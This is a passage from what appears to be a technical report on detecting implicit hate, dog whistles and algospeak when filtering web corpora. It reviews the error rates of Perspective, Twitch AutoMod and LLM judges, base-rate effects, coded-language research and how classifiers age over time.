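The 33.2% miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen is doubtful because it conflicts with the accuracy given in the same row of the paper. The test set was half hateful and half harmless, so accuracy should equal 100% minus the average of the two error rates. For OpenAI that gives 80.6%, but the stated accuracy is 70.3%. If the accuracy and the false positive rate are right, OpenAI missed about 54% of the hateful statements, close to the 53.4% it missed on Social Bias Frames. All the other rows in the table pass this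 check, so it would be unwise to rank OpenAI first based on the 33.2%.

Every service missed more on ToxiGen than on Civil Comments, and Perspective had the largest gap. Part of its gap may arise because its maker, Jigsaw, also published Civil Comments, so Perspective may be better suited to that dataset. The threshold for flagging a statement also matters. Hartmann and colleagues report an AUC of 82.9% for Perspective on ToxiGen, which means that a random hateful statement scores higher than a random harmless one 82.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Perspective's scores therefore separate implicit hate from harmless statements fairly well, but most of the hateful statements score below the threshold used in the test.

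A developer could lower the threshold to catch more implicit hate, but this would also flag more harmless text. Latent Hatred suggests that the increase can be large. Perspective caught 61.3% of the implicit hate in that dataset, but half of the tweets it flagged were harmless. The figures imply that Perspective flagged about 35% of the harmless tweets, compared with 1.2% of the harmless statements in ToxiGen. ElSherief and colleagues may have used a lower threshold, and the harmless tweets of hate groups probably also look more like hate than ToxiGen's harmless statements do. Perspective's developer notes advise a high threshold for training data, which would miss more implicit hate.

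Google's service had low miss rates because it flagged too many statements. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, only half of which were hateful.

To find out which words caused the errors, Hartmann and colleagues masked words in the misclassified texts and measured how the scores changed. Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" pushed harmless texts above the threshold, while "lucky", "health" and "brave" helped keep hateful texts below it. The euphemistic endorsement of the fire would likely be harder to catch for the same reason, since it says that the town is "healthier". In a separate test, they swapped the names of groups in otherwise identical sentences. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than those with the majority term. The services also missed attacks that used unfamiliar names for a group, much as Perspective did in the dog-whistle test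 by Mendelsohn and colleagues.

Some of the texts the services missed may not be hateful. Two of the researchers read 1,086 texts from ToxiGen and another dataset, HateXplain, that were labeled hateful but that the services had not flagged. Depending on the service, they disagreed with the label in 7% to 12% of cases and were unsure in another 12% to 18%. Even if all the texts they disputed or were unsure about were harmless, Perspective would still have missed most of the implicit hate in ToxiGen, but small differences between services mean little.

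### The audit of Twitch

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod, the automatic chat filter on the streaming site Twitch. The team opened streams that nobody else could see and had chatbots post more than 107,000 comments from four datasets, with the discrimination filters at their strictest setting. AutoMod stopped 22% of the hateful comments overall, but only 6.8% of those from Latent Hatred and ToxiGen.

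The ToxiGen result is especially poor because a small classifier had already detected every statement used. To avoid mislabelled statements, the researchers took only those that RoBERTa, another small language model, had scored as at least 80% likely to be toxic. AutoMod still let about 93% of them through.

A stricter setting made little difference to AutoMod on Latent Hatred. It caught 5.3% of the hateful tweets at its lowest active level and 6.4% at its highest. Perspective's misses were partly due to its threshold, since it ranked most implicit hate above harmless text but didn't flag it. AutoMod seems to detect too little implicit hate for a different threshold to help much.

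AutoMod does respond to slurs. Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive posts from Social Bias Frames that AutoMod had missed, checked that none contained a slur, and replaced the ordinary name of the targeted group with a slur for it. AutoMod then removed all 110. Removing them was correct, because the slurs made them worse, but the posts were already offensive without them. The researchers also had a language model write educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive terms, and AutoMod blocked 98.5% of those at its strictest setting. Of the hateful comments it missed across three of the datasets, 89.8% had no swear words.

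AutoMod also appears to classify each message separately. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages, and it blocked the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones. This is a weak test of context, because the added messages were unrelated and didn't change what the others meant. But a filter that classifies each message separately would miss any endorsement that depends on the remark it answers, as the burglary statistic did.

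### The same error rates on a million texts

Half of the items in the five-service test were hateful, a far higher share than on the web. In a hypothetical collection of a million texts, 5,000 of them hateful, a scorer with Perspective's error rates on ToxiGen would catch 24.6% of the hateful texts and wrongly flag 1.2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 1,230 | 3,770 | 5,000 |
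| Harmless | 11,940 | 983,060 | 995,000 |
| Total | 13,170 | 986,830 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9% of the flagged texts are hateful, because the false positive rate of 1.2% applies to 995,000 harmless texts and produces about 12,000 false positives. On a balanced test set, with as many hateful texts as harmless ones, the same scorer would have a precision of 95%.

Removing everything the scorer flagged would reduce the hateful share of the collection from 0.50% to 0.38%. It would also remove almost ten harmless texts for every hateful one. If the scorer relies on group names, many of those harmless texts would be about minorities.

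Results on a real collection could be better than this. Some of its hateful texts would contain slurs, which are easier to catch, and most of its harmless texts would not mention minority groups, whereas nearly all of ToxiGen's do. The example still shows why a developer needs both error rates and an estimate of how common hateful text is before deciding whether a filter is worthwhile.

### Large language models as judges

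An LLM judge is a large language model that labels text according to written guidelines. Unlike a word list, it can use knowledge of the world to work out what an author is implying, as readers of implicit text must.

The first language models tested on this task often labelled harmless posts hateful. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 (7B), Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 on all three datasets with five styles of prompt. Llama 2 and Mixtral over-flagged many harmless posts in Latent Hatred and Social Bias Frames. One was a news headline about vandals who had targeted the home of black women in Maryland, where the model mistook a description of harm for approval of it. The same two models did not over-flag ToxiGen, whose harmless statements seldom combine a minority group with a sensitive topic. GPT-3.5 was more balanced and, if anything, missed slightly too much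 hate.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a developer could use the models' confidence to identify wrong answers. This hardly worked on Latent Hatred. The best of three methods, which uses the probability that the model gives to its answer, ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only about 65% of the time. The same method reached roughly 90% or better on ToxiGen, the easier dataset.

These models are now several generations old. Shukla and colleagues gave Twitch's community guidelines to seven newer language models, with between 2 and 70 billion parameters, and found that they outperformed AutoMod, a widely used filter. But newer models still make many mistakes on implicit hate. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4, given five examples, labelled 75.4% of Social Bias Frames and 64.5% of Latent Hatred correctly. The paper's own system reached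 82.3% and 69.6%. It first sorts comments by what a reader would need to understand them. It sends the simple ones to a small model and uses GPT-4 to explain obscure references in some of the others and reconstruct missing context for the rest.

GPT-4 came out in 2023, so these scores probably understate what the best current models can do. The labels also limit how high any score can go. BERT, a far weaker model than GPT-4, reached 78.3% on Latent Hatred in 2021 after training on thousands of its tweets. The comparison is rough because the test sets may differ in their mix of hateful and harmless tweets, but BERT's advantage was probably that it could learn these labellers' habits.

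Some of the labels can't be determined from the text alone. Wang and colleagues count "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities" as a failure of their system. The remark is vicious if said to a member of a persecuted minority, but kind if said to a child leaving for the summer. Without the setting, "uncertain" would be the right answer, but the dataset allows only hate or no hate.

Results with the GPT-5 family suggest that the main error has shifted from missing hate to flagging harmless text. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts with human labels on about 7,800 machine-written texts, covering both explicit and implicit hate. The model caught 91.8% of the hateful texts with a precision of 81.7%. It labelled 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. In *ParsHate*, GPT-5 missed less implicit hate than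 a version of Llama 3 trained on the dataset, but it flagged more harmless metaphors. The trained Llama 3 and a trained Gemma 3 had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 84 out of 100 on explicit hate but only 3 and 6 on implicit hate. Using a newer model does not seem to help much if nearly all its training examples are explicit.

Over-flagging matters more on the web than in a test set. The counts from Becker and colleagues imply that GPT-5-mini flagged about 18% of the harmless texts. On the invented million, a judge with those error rates would miss only 410 hateful texts instead of 3,770, but would wrongly flag about 177,000 harmless ones. The real number of wrongly flagged texts would surely be lower because, unlike most web pages, the harmless texts in their test came from prompts about identity groups, some of them designed to get past a model's safeguards. Even so, a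 developer can't assume that a judge with high recall is safe to use as a filter.

The names of groups also still influence the verdicts. GPT-5-mini agreed with the human labels much better on texts about Christians (an F1 of 0.96) than on texts about Asian people (0.75). Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *When to Invoke* by putting different groups into the same sentence, such as one saying that some group "should not be allowed to live here". In their illustration, a model scores the sentence 0.88 when it is about black people and 0.69 when it is about white people. Their remedy detects such gaps and prompts the model again, after which the scores are 0.72 and 0.71. However, the second prompt tells the model to keep the scores within 0.02 of each other, so their consistency doesn't show that the model has become better at recognizing hate.

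The last obstacle is computing time. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 1.84 seconds per comment for their system on Social Bias Frames and 6.40 seconds for a rival system in which language models debate each comment, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 seconds for small classifiers. At 1.84 seconds each, the 2.16 billion pages of a single crawl snapshot would take about 126 years to process one after another, and a web page is usually much longer than a comment. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

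## Dog whistles and words with a second meaning for insiders

Searching a page for a list of known dog whistles takes far less computation than asking a large language model to judge the page. Whether the search would catch coded endorsement depends on how much a word with a second meaning for insiders indicates about its author and the text around it.

The term "dog whistle" comes from opinion polling. Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, traces it to Richard Morin of the Washington Post. Morin wrote in 1988 that small changes to a poll question could produce very different answers, because respondents heard something in it that the researchers did not.

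### Signalling who the speaker is

The linguists Henderson and McCready treat dog whistles in *Signaling without Saying* as mainly carrying social meaning, which is information about the kind of person who talks that way. *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology* (McCready, 2020) describes the two types of dog whistle that the pair distinguish.

An identifying dog whistle signals the speaker's group to insiders without changing the message. In 2003 George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness of the American people. Most listeners heard a pleasantry, but evangelical Christians recognized a phrase from their worship. In 2016 the Green Party candidate Jill Stein criticized agencies tied to "big pharma". The phrase only means large drug companies, but opponents of vaccines use it so often that people across the internet accused her of opposing vaccines, although she had said that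 they work.

An enriching dog whistle also adds to the message. In 2014 Congressman Paul Ryan described a "tailspin of culture" in "our inner cities", with generations of men not working. Everyone heard a remark about inner cities, and some listeners also took it to be about black people.

Targeting the identifying type would do little to help a filter find endorsement of harm. Bush's phrase doesn't endorse anything harmful, and a filter that dropped every page containing it would mostly remove hymns and sermons.

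### Overt and covert dog whistles

Saul divides dog whistles by whether the target audience notices them. With an overt one, the speaker wants insiders to recognize the message. For example, Bush made a point of opposing the Dred Scott decision, the 1857 Supreme Court ruling that no black person could be a US citizen. That puzzled many viewers, who assumed everyone opposed it. But opponents of abortion often bring up Dred Scott when they discuss Roe v. Wade, so they understood that he wanted Roe overturned.

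A covert dog whistle works only if its audience does not notice it. Saul's main example is a 1988 advertisement for George H. W. Bush about Willie Horton, a black prisoner who attacked a couple while on temporary release. Bush's opponent had supported the release programme as governor. The advertisement showed Horton's photograph but never mentioned race. Campaign data show that racially resentful voters were more likely to favour Bush the more they saw of the advertisement. The link weakened after Jesse Jackson publicly called the advertisement racist. In Saul's view, the advertisement made viewers' existing racial attitudes influence their vote without telling them anything new about race.

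One of the three tests for implicit endorsement is whether a sympathetic reader would take the text as approval. Covert dog whistles are a problem for this test because a sympathizer, who would recognize an overt dog whistle, could sincerely report noticing nothing in a covert one.

### Whether the second meaning is in the word

The philosopher Khoo (2017), in *Code words in political discourse*, argues that code words "are not code for anything". Listeners combine what a speaker says with what they already believe. His everyday example, in The Philosophers' Magazine, is that someone who hears that John went out without an umbrella, and who believes that anyone who does so in the rain gets wet, will conclude that John got wet. "Inner city" works in the same way:

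- **Statement:** the food stamp programme mainly helps inner-city families.
- **Existing belief:** inner-city families are mostly poor and black.
- **Inference:** the programme mainly helps poor black families.

The speaker has asserted only the first line and can deny the third. Khoo supports this view by checking which sentences contradict themselves. "Smith is a funny man who is not humorous" is consistent because "funny" has two meanings. "Smith is an inner city pastor who lives and works in the suburbs" contradicts itself, so "inner city" has no separate racial meaning that would make the sentence consistent. Race isn't a fixed background part of the meaning either, since "inner city families, most of whom are white" is not a contradiction.

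Khoo describes a 2007 experiment by White in which people read a news story about a congressman defending food stamps for "African American", "inner city", "poor" or "American" families. White readers' racial prejudice became a significantly stronger predictor of opposition to the programme only in the "inner city" version. Khoo argues that this happened because the wording let prejudiced readers oppose the programme while telling themselves and others that their reasons were economic.

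McCready objects that if beliefs about the place fully explained the effect of "inner city", any description of the same place would have that effect, yet "downtown neighborhoods" does not. McCready concludes that the phrase must have become a signal partly by convention. Khoo anticipates the objection and replies that people can believe something about a place under one description and not under another. He calls his theory provisional and suggests an experiment to test it against the idea that the phrase simply triggers associations. If that idea is right, the phrase should trigger them even when a speaker is complaining that politicians say "inner city" to scare voters.

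On both accounts, a glossary that translates "inner city" as "black" records what some readers infer, which is not necessarily what the author meant.

### What a word reveals about its author

McCready models the listener's reasoning with Bayes' rule, which combines how common a group is with how often its members use a word:

P(insider | word) = P(word | insider) × P(insider) ÷ P(word)

Here P(word) is the share of all texts that contain the word. Suppose insiders use a word in 20% of their texts and everyone else uses it in 1% of theirs. The table applies the rule to two invented collections of a million texts.

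| | Insiders write 5% of texts | Insiders write 0.1% of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Insider texts with the word | 10,000 | 200 |
| Other texts with the word | 9,500 | 9,990 |
| Chance that a text with the word is by an insider | 51% | 2% |
| Insider texts without the word | 40,000 | 800 |

The first collection resembles a forum that insiders favour, and the second is closer to the open web. In both, insiders are 20 times as likely as others to use the word. In the first collection, about half the texts containing the word are by insiders. In the second, a filter that dropped every text containing the word would remove 10,190 texts, only 200 of them by insiders, and would miss another 800 insider texts. Some of the 200 would be harmless, since insiders also write about ordinary topics such as football and the weather.

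Requiring two such words would improve precision. If authors used them independently, a text in the second collection that contained both would have a 29% chance of being by an insider. But only 4% of insider texts would contain both, so the filter would miss the other 96%.

A list works much better for words that outsiders almost never use. If others used the word in only 0.001% of their texts, the chance in the second collection would rise from 2% to 95%. A philosophy talk at the Australian National University distinguished "sense codes", which have an innocent meaning as cover, from "nonsense codes", which have none. Once someone has explained a nonsense code, a blocklist can catch it with few mistakes. A blocklist is little use against "88", because it is also an ordinary number as well as a Nazi code for "Heil Hitler", an example from Saul's *Dogwhistles and figleaves*. According to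 the talk, only sense codes can recruit new members, so the codes that spread an ideology are harder to catch with a list.

### The glossary and the Perspective test

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, with over 1,000 variant forms, from academic work, news coverage, blogs and community wikis. Each entry gives a covert meaning, a source and a real example. They classed 76 entries as racist, 73 as antisemitic, 73 as transphobic, 48 as white supremacist and only three as liberal.

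They tested Perspective API with 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors. Each template had a gap for the name of a group, and filling the gaps with ordinary group names, slurs or dog whistles produced 7,665 sentences. Perspective API rated the sentences with dog whistles as less toxic, and their average scores for severe toxicity and attacks on identity were also lower.

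Slurs, especially antisemitic ones, also scored lower on average than ordinary group names. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective may not recognize some slurs as names for groups. If so, its scores depended heavily on whether it recognized a group name. The test may understate the problem, because someone who chooses a dog whistle to avoid detection is unlikely to put it in an openly hateful sentence.

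The team also tested GPT-3, now mainly of historical interest. It gave the covert meaning in 8.5% of its answers when asked only what a term meant, and in 54.3% when the prompt defined dog whistles and asked what the term "secretly" meant. When asked to list dog whistles, it produced 153 of the 340, including 69.4% of those from formal or offline settings but only 12.9% of those from informal online ones. The experiment can't show whether GPT-3 learned the codes from people who used them or from articles exposing them.

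### Silent Signals

A glossary lists the words to look for, but someone still has to decide whether each use is coded. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, used GPT-4 to decide. They searched speeches in the US Congress and comments from 45 controversial Reddit forums for the glossary's terms and found about seven million matches. They sampled roughly 100,000 of these and gave them to GPT-4 in batches, each with a term and its coded meaning. They ran each batch three times and kept only the passages that GPT-4 labeled as coded every time.

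This left 16,550 examples, or about one match in six. The true share of coded uses could be higher, because the method favors precision over recall. However, the researchers chose forums where coded language was likely and excluded or undersampled a few terms with mostly innocent uses, such as "federal reserve" and "single". A search of ordinary web pages would probably find a smaller share.

GPT-4's precision was about 96% on a small hand-labelled set, but when the researchers checked 400 of the final examples, they judged 85.3% correct. In some of the incorrect examples, the term was coded but had a different meaning from the one in the glossary. One Reddit user used "terrorists" to mean liberals, while the glossary lists the word as anti-Muslim. Counting such cases as correct raises the figure to 89.4%.

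Most of the remaining errors were passages that mentioned the coded meaning without endorsing it. In 2001, for example, Congresswoman Cynthia McKinney warned that Muslims feared America's "terrorist campaign" would become "a war against Islam", and GPT-4 later labelled this a dog whistle. A filter trained on the dataset would learn to remove some criticism of prejudice along with the prejudice.

Kruk and colleagues also compared models with 62 paid workers on 100 passages, half containing dog whistles. The workers correctly judged whether a dog whistle was present 66.8% of the time. Gemini was correct 86.7% of the time when given a few examples, but its accuracy fell to 73.5% when it had to define the dog whistle. The reference answers came from the glossary and two members of the research team, so some of the workers' errors may have been disagreements about what counts as coded.

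### Finding codes that nobody has listed

In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) set the harder task of discovering dog whistles missing from the list. A system receives a collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles that occur in it, and has to find the rest. Their system, EarShot, looks for posts similar to those containing the known terms. In one version, a language model then lists the terms in those posts that it classifies as dog whistles.

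On seven million tweets, the best model in that version, Llama 3.1 8B, found 60% of the hidden terms, but its precision was 0.94%, so a moderator would have to check more than 100 suggestions for each correct one. A stricter version reached 10% precision but found only about two of the hidden terms. Some "wrong" suggestions may have been real dog whistles missing from the glossary, so the true precision may be higher. But the researchers had built the collection so that one tweet in seven contained a listed term. Ordinary text would contain far fewer, so precision would probably be lower.

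EarShot also missed emoji and many recent codes, such as "jogger", a racist code from 2020. Its language models were small even for 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do. Newer models should recognize more of the established codes, but they still have to infer the meaning of a code from context if it appeared after their training.

### Who decides that a phrase is coded

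A dog whistle is designed to be deniable, so a denial can't clear the speaker, and someone who meant the words literally has no obvious way to prove it. Quaranto notes in *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them* that critics of phrases such as "law and order" often infer a racist intention from the words. Ryan told his critics that his remark had nothing to do with race and that poverty was rural too. Quillette's 2023 opinion piece *Whistling in the Dark* calls the search for code words "a desperate rearguard strategy to maintain a moral high ground."

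The glossary entry for "sex-based rights" illustrates the dispute over whether a phrase has a hidden meaning. Mendelsohn and colleagues give its covert meaning as "Trans people threaten cis women's rights", citing a critic who considers the phrase a wholesome-sounding cover for bigotry. Their example is a 2020 tweet in which J.K. Rowling objects to demands that women give up "our hard-won sex-based rights". Taken literally, the phrase refers to legal protections that women have because of their sex, and Rowling openly says that these are under threat. Her critics say the phrase makes hostility to trans people sound like a defence of women.

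People who compile glossaries of dog whistles have good evidence that coded appeals exist. Saul quotes the Republican strategist Lee Atwater, who described how politicians moved from racial slurs in 1954 to talk of "forced busing" and "states' rights" by 1968. Experiments like White's show that a phrase can change how prejudice affects people's opinions. Insiders have little reason to confirm a code, so a glossary limited to codes they had admitted using would be nearly empty.

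But the choice of entries can be biased. The small number of liberal dog whistles might reflect how people talk or where the researchers looked, which included wiki glossaries of far-right and anti-trans language. Mendelsohn and colleagues acknowledge that they are outsiders to nearly all the groups concerned and have an adversarial relationship with many. They also warn that most of the terms have harmless meanings that may be more common than the coded ones, and that some, such as "goy" and "baby mama", came from the communities the dog whistles target.

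Audiences can also hear a coded meaning that the speaker did not intend. Khoo cites research on white blue-collar voters in 1980s Michigan, who took the Democrats' appeals to "fairness" to be about race, which hurt the party. Saul allows for unintentional dog whistles, such as the news reports that replayed the Horton advertisement, while other scholars hold that a dog whistle must be intentional.

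Developers can filter a corpus without settling that argument, because a coded phrase is not by itself an endorsement of harm. Even as his critics read it, Ryan's sentence expresses a stereotype about black men but doesn't present harm to them as good or deserved. A labeller could record the stereotype separately and mark the page as endorsing harm only if the rest of the text does.

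## Altered spellings, substitute words and how they change over time

Algospeak consists of altered spellings and substitute words that people use to keep automated moderation from recognising a topic. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) describes its purpose as reaching a broad audience while excluding machines. A dog whistle, by contrast, hides its message from people outside a group.

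Much of the research concerns TikTok. In an early study, *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 creators who were trying to get around restrictions on their videos, for instance by writing "le$bean" for "lesbian". People who write this way are often discussing their own lives. The linguist Adam Aleksic told The 21st Show, a radio programme, that "unalive", meaning to kill or to die by suicide, caught on in a TikTok mental health community whose members needed a way to share stories and resources.

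Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024) surveyed 627 British TikTok users for *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*. Marginalised users often felt that TikTok censored their posts even when the posts broke no rules. The survey measured users' beliefs, not what TikTok removed, but the belief alone gives these users a reason to disguise words. A filter that treated every disguised word as a sign of harm would remove many of their posts.

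### What each device does to a filter

The main devices are character swaps, sound-alikes, emoji and harmless-looking substitute words. They affect a filter's tokenizer and classifier differently. The tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before a model processes it, so a common word usually stays whole while an unfamiliar spelling breaks into fragments. The classifier then scores the tokens based on its training text, which may be years old.

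| Device | Word blocklist | Tokenizer | Classifier trained on older text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character swap ("m0b") | Misses it unless that spelling is listed | Usually splits it into fragments | Often copes with common swaps, less often with rare ones |
| Sound-alike ("Kovit" for "Covid") | Misses it unless that spelling is listed | Usually splits it into fragments | May treat it as a spelling mistake |
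| Emoji in place of a word | Misses it unless the emoji is listed | Gives it one or more tokens of its own | Depends on whether people already used the emoji that way |
| Substitute word ("mascara" for sexual assault) | Misses it, or drops pages about make-up | Keeps it as ordinary text | Takes the ordinary meaning unless nearby words suggest otherwise |

These are general tendencies, and the exact fragments vary between tokenizers. Restoring the original letters reverses many character swaps, but it doesn't help with substitute words that are already spelled normally, such as "mascara", which The Independent's *From ‘unalive’ to ‘Let’s go Brandon’* lists among the workarounds.

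### The trade-off between being understood and being detected

The more words a writer disguises, the fewer readers will follow the message. Fillies and colleagues describe the share of readers who still understand it with a curve:

share who understand = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(d − m)))

Here d is the amount of disguise, m is the amount at which half the readers no longer understand, and k sets how steeply understanding falls. Detection should fall along a similar curve. The writer wants to maximise the share of readers who understand multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. Suppose that with light disguise 90% of readers understand and a filter catches 80% of posts, so the product is 18%. With moderate disguise the figures might be 60% and 40%, which doubles the product to 36%. With heavy disguise they might be 20% and 10%, which brings it back down to 18%.

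To test the idea, the researchers wrote 20 sentences of Covid misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long. GPT-4o picked the six words in each sentence that most influenced its classification of the sentence, and a researcher disguised them in turn, starting with the most influential. The researchers applied seven kinds of disguise to each sentence at five levels, from about 10% to 50% of the words, which produced 700 items. Seven language models then judged whether each item contained misinformation and, in a separate task, tried to restore the original words.

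As disguise increased, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and type of disguise, and restoration of the original wording fell in 33. The type of disguise mattered more than the model. GPT-4o mini flagged over 80% of sentences at the heaviest level of one kind of altered spelling, but only 20% at the fourth level of code words.

Code words also reduced the models' understanding the most. In all seven models, restoration fell below half after roughly one code word. Detection fell below half only after 1.7 to 2.7 code words in six of the models. (For GPT-4o mini, the paper gives 2.7 in one place and 3.7 in another.) The models could therefore flag a sentence as misinformation without being able to say what its disguised words stood for.

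The result probably understates how well code words work among people, because the readers were language models, and a person who has often seen "unalive" already knows what it means. Covid misinformation may also be easier to detect than endorsement of harm, since a reader can recognise a familiar false claim from the words that are still spelled normally.

### Finding disguised words

*Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to mark camouflaged words in five European languages. The researchers wrote a program that camouflages words with swapped characters, inserted punctuation or reordered syllables. The model reached an overall F1 of 0.88 out of 1, but it may do worse on spellings that people invent later, since the same program produced the training and test examples.

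Even a perfect detector of this kind would only recover the undisguised text, which may be harmless, such as a post about surviving a suicide attempt. Such a detector also can't catch a substitute that is an ordinary word spelled normally.

### Operation Google

The code words of 2016 were ordinary words of this kind. On 22 September, a thread on /pol/, the politics board of the forum 4chan, called for "Operation Google". Google had just announced machine-learning tools against online abuse, part of the work that led to Perspective API. The thread urged people to confuse such tools by replacing racial slurs with names of technology companies and products, such as "Google" for black people and "Skype" for Jews.

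*Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of the board, found that "Google" appeared there that day at more than five times its normal rate. The spike had ended by 26 September, although both words seemed to have become part of the board's vocabulary. The slurs they were supposed to replace remained about as common as before, so a blocklist would still have caught much of the board's abuse.

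The campaign's hashtags barely spread to Twitter. On their busiest day, the most popular one appeared in five of the three million tweets sampled. But hashtags are a poor measure of how far the code spread, because a tweet can use a code word without one. Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, searched for the words themselves and found 1,048 hateful examples. In their data, coded use peaked around 4 October, the day after the Telegraph published an article explaining the code, so exposure evidently didn't end its use at once.

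Magu and colleagues then trained a classifier to separate coded from ordinary uses, adding 951 harmless tweets that contained the same words. It was right 79% of the time, missing 17% of the hateful tweets and flagging 25% of the harmless ones. It relied on the surrounding words, and coded tweets often included "gas", "white" or a far-right hashtag. A politely worded endorsement would contain fewer of these clues. On the open web, where few pages that mention Skype use it as a code word, false positives would again outnumber correct flags.

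### How "unalive" became ordinary

Someone coins a coded term, others spread it, and eventually outsiders learn what it means. Users may then drop it. Daniel Klug, one of the researchers who interviewed the TikTok creators, describes this cycle in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*. He says that once TikTok's filters catch an altered spelling, people move to new codes, images or even gestures. In Scientific American's *The Internet Is Making Us Fluent in Algospeak*, Aleksic's interviewer observes that new slang now rises and falls within days or weeks.

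Other terms stay in use after people no longer need them to disguise a subject. Grammarphobia's *To unalive, or not to unalive* (2024) traces the verb "unalive" to a 2013 Spider-Man cartoon, in which a character who can't bring himself to say "the k-word" proposes to "unalive" his enemies. The word was a joke there, not a way to evade a filter. It appeared on TikTok in early 2021, and the American Dialect Society named it Euphemism of the Year for 2021. By 2024 pupils were writing essays about Hamlet "unaliving himself", and a museum placard in Seattle used the word for the death of the singer Kurt Cobain. The Independent describes students of English in New Jersey who know "unalive" but may never have heard "suicide".

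A blocklist entry for "unalive" would now remove school essays and museum text, and find few endorsements of harm.

A third possibility is that a word keeps both its old and new meanings indefinitely. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) looked for ordinary English words that had become insults without losing their original sense. From 21,263 entries in existing word lists, they found 19, including "snowflake" and "curry". This count is weak evidence of how common such words are, because the two language models that chose the candidates were inconsistent from one run to the next. Putting "snowflake" on a blocklist would cause the same trouble as "88", since the list would also remove weather reports.

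### How classifiers age

A trained classifier has a similar problem, because it learns from the vocabulary of a particular period. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) measured the effect in *No Time Like the Present*, using 256,173 reader comments submitted to a German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators had rejected about 17,000 of them. The classifiers judged comments solely by the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs.

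A classifier trained on the first year's comments had an F1 of 0.655 in November 2019 and 0.473 the following June. Part of that drop must have been because the later comments were harder to judge, since a comparison classifier, trained on the same number of comments from the whole period, also declined, from 0.693 to 0.572. The gap between the two classifiers grew from 0.04 to 0.10, and that increase is a better estimate of the effect of ageing. The estimate may be somewhat low, since only a third of the comparison classifier's training comments came from the test months.

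The pandemic was probably a large part of the cause. "Corona" appeared about 3,000 times in the comments from March and April 2020, but was absent from the older classifier's training data. Ordinary news can therefore make a filter outdated, just as deliberate evasion can. In a second test, classifiers lost up to 0.31 in F1 on comments written after their training data, but little or nothing on comments written before it. Justen and colleagues suggest that this is because news coverage keeps its old vocabulary as it adds new words.

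*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) found larger effects of time in datasets that covered longer periods or were collected by keyword search. Latent Hatred also contains some data collected by keyword search.

Evidence on larger language models is less clear. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60 over those years. The researchers suspect that models rely on older associations, such as "gammon" as a kind of ham, and miss newer ones, such as its use as a political insult.

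There are two reasons to doubt that this decline shows ageing. First, GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, later than any of the posts. Second, the share of posts that were hateful fell from about half in 2017 to about 30% in 2022, judging by the scores of models that flagged almost nothing. F1 on hateful posts falls as they become rarer, even if a model's error rates stay the same. The published scores imply that GPT-4o caught about 80% of hateful posts in both years, while the share of harmless posts it flagged rose from about 30% to 36%.

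In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues isolated the effect of new words by replacing one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", that kept the meaning the same. Six of the 20 models changed their classification more than 10% of the time. GPT-4o did so 9.4% of the time and Perspective API 2.9%. A model's ranking on four standard test sets, including Latent Hatred, did not reliably predict its performance in either experiment.

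### Old lists and new crawl snapshots

Developers often combine crawl snapshots from many years and run the same filters on all of them. None of these studies tracks coded terms across Common Crawl releases, so the effect on a corpus has to be inferred from social media and newspaper comments. Algospeak may well be rarer on the wider web, since people writing on personal sites don't need to avoid TikTok's filters, but "unalive" suggests that some of it gets there anyway.

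Suppose a blocklist compiled in 2020 covers 60% of the coded uses in that year's snapshot, and each year writers replace a fifth of the codes in use. Coverage would fall to 48% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 31% in 2023 and 25% in 2024. It would average 40% across five snapshots of equal size, so a developer who checked the list only against the 2020 snapshot would overestimate its overall coverage by half. These rates are invented, but with any steady turnover, checking only the first snapshot would overestimate coverage.

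Updating the list and rerunning it on every snapshot would recover some of the loss, but it would also apply new meanings to old pages. A page in a 2014 snapshot can't be using "Skype" in the sense coined in September 2016. A developer could apply each entry only to snapshots made after its coded meaning appeared. This would still catch some pages that use the word in its ordinary sense, because a snapshot's date shows when a crawler copied a page, which may be years after it was written.

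Later snapshots also contain explanations of earlier codes. Suppose a historian publishes an article in 2024 about the burning of the Vellish quarter and mentions that sympathisers called it "lantern night". A language model trained on that article could learn what the toast in an older snapshot meant. Blocklisting "lantern night" would remove both the article and the toast, and a model trained on the remaining data would be less able to recognise the code when judging other pages.

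## Irony, rhetorical questions and deniable jokes

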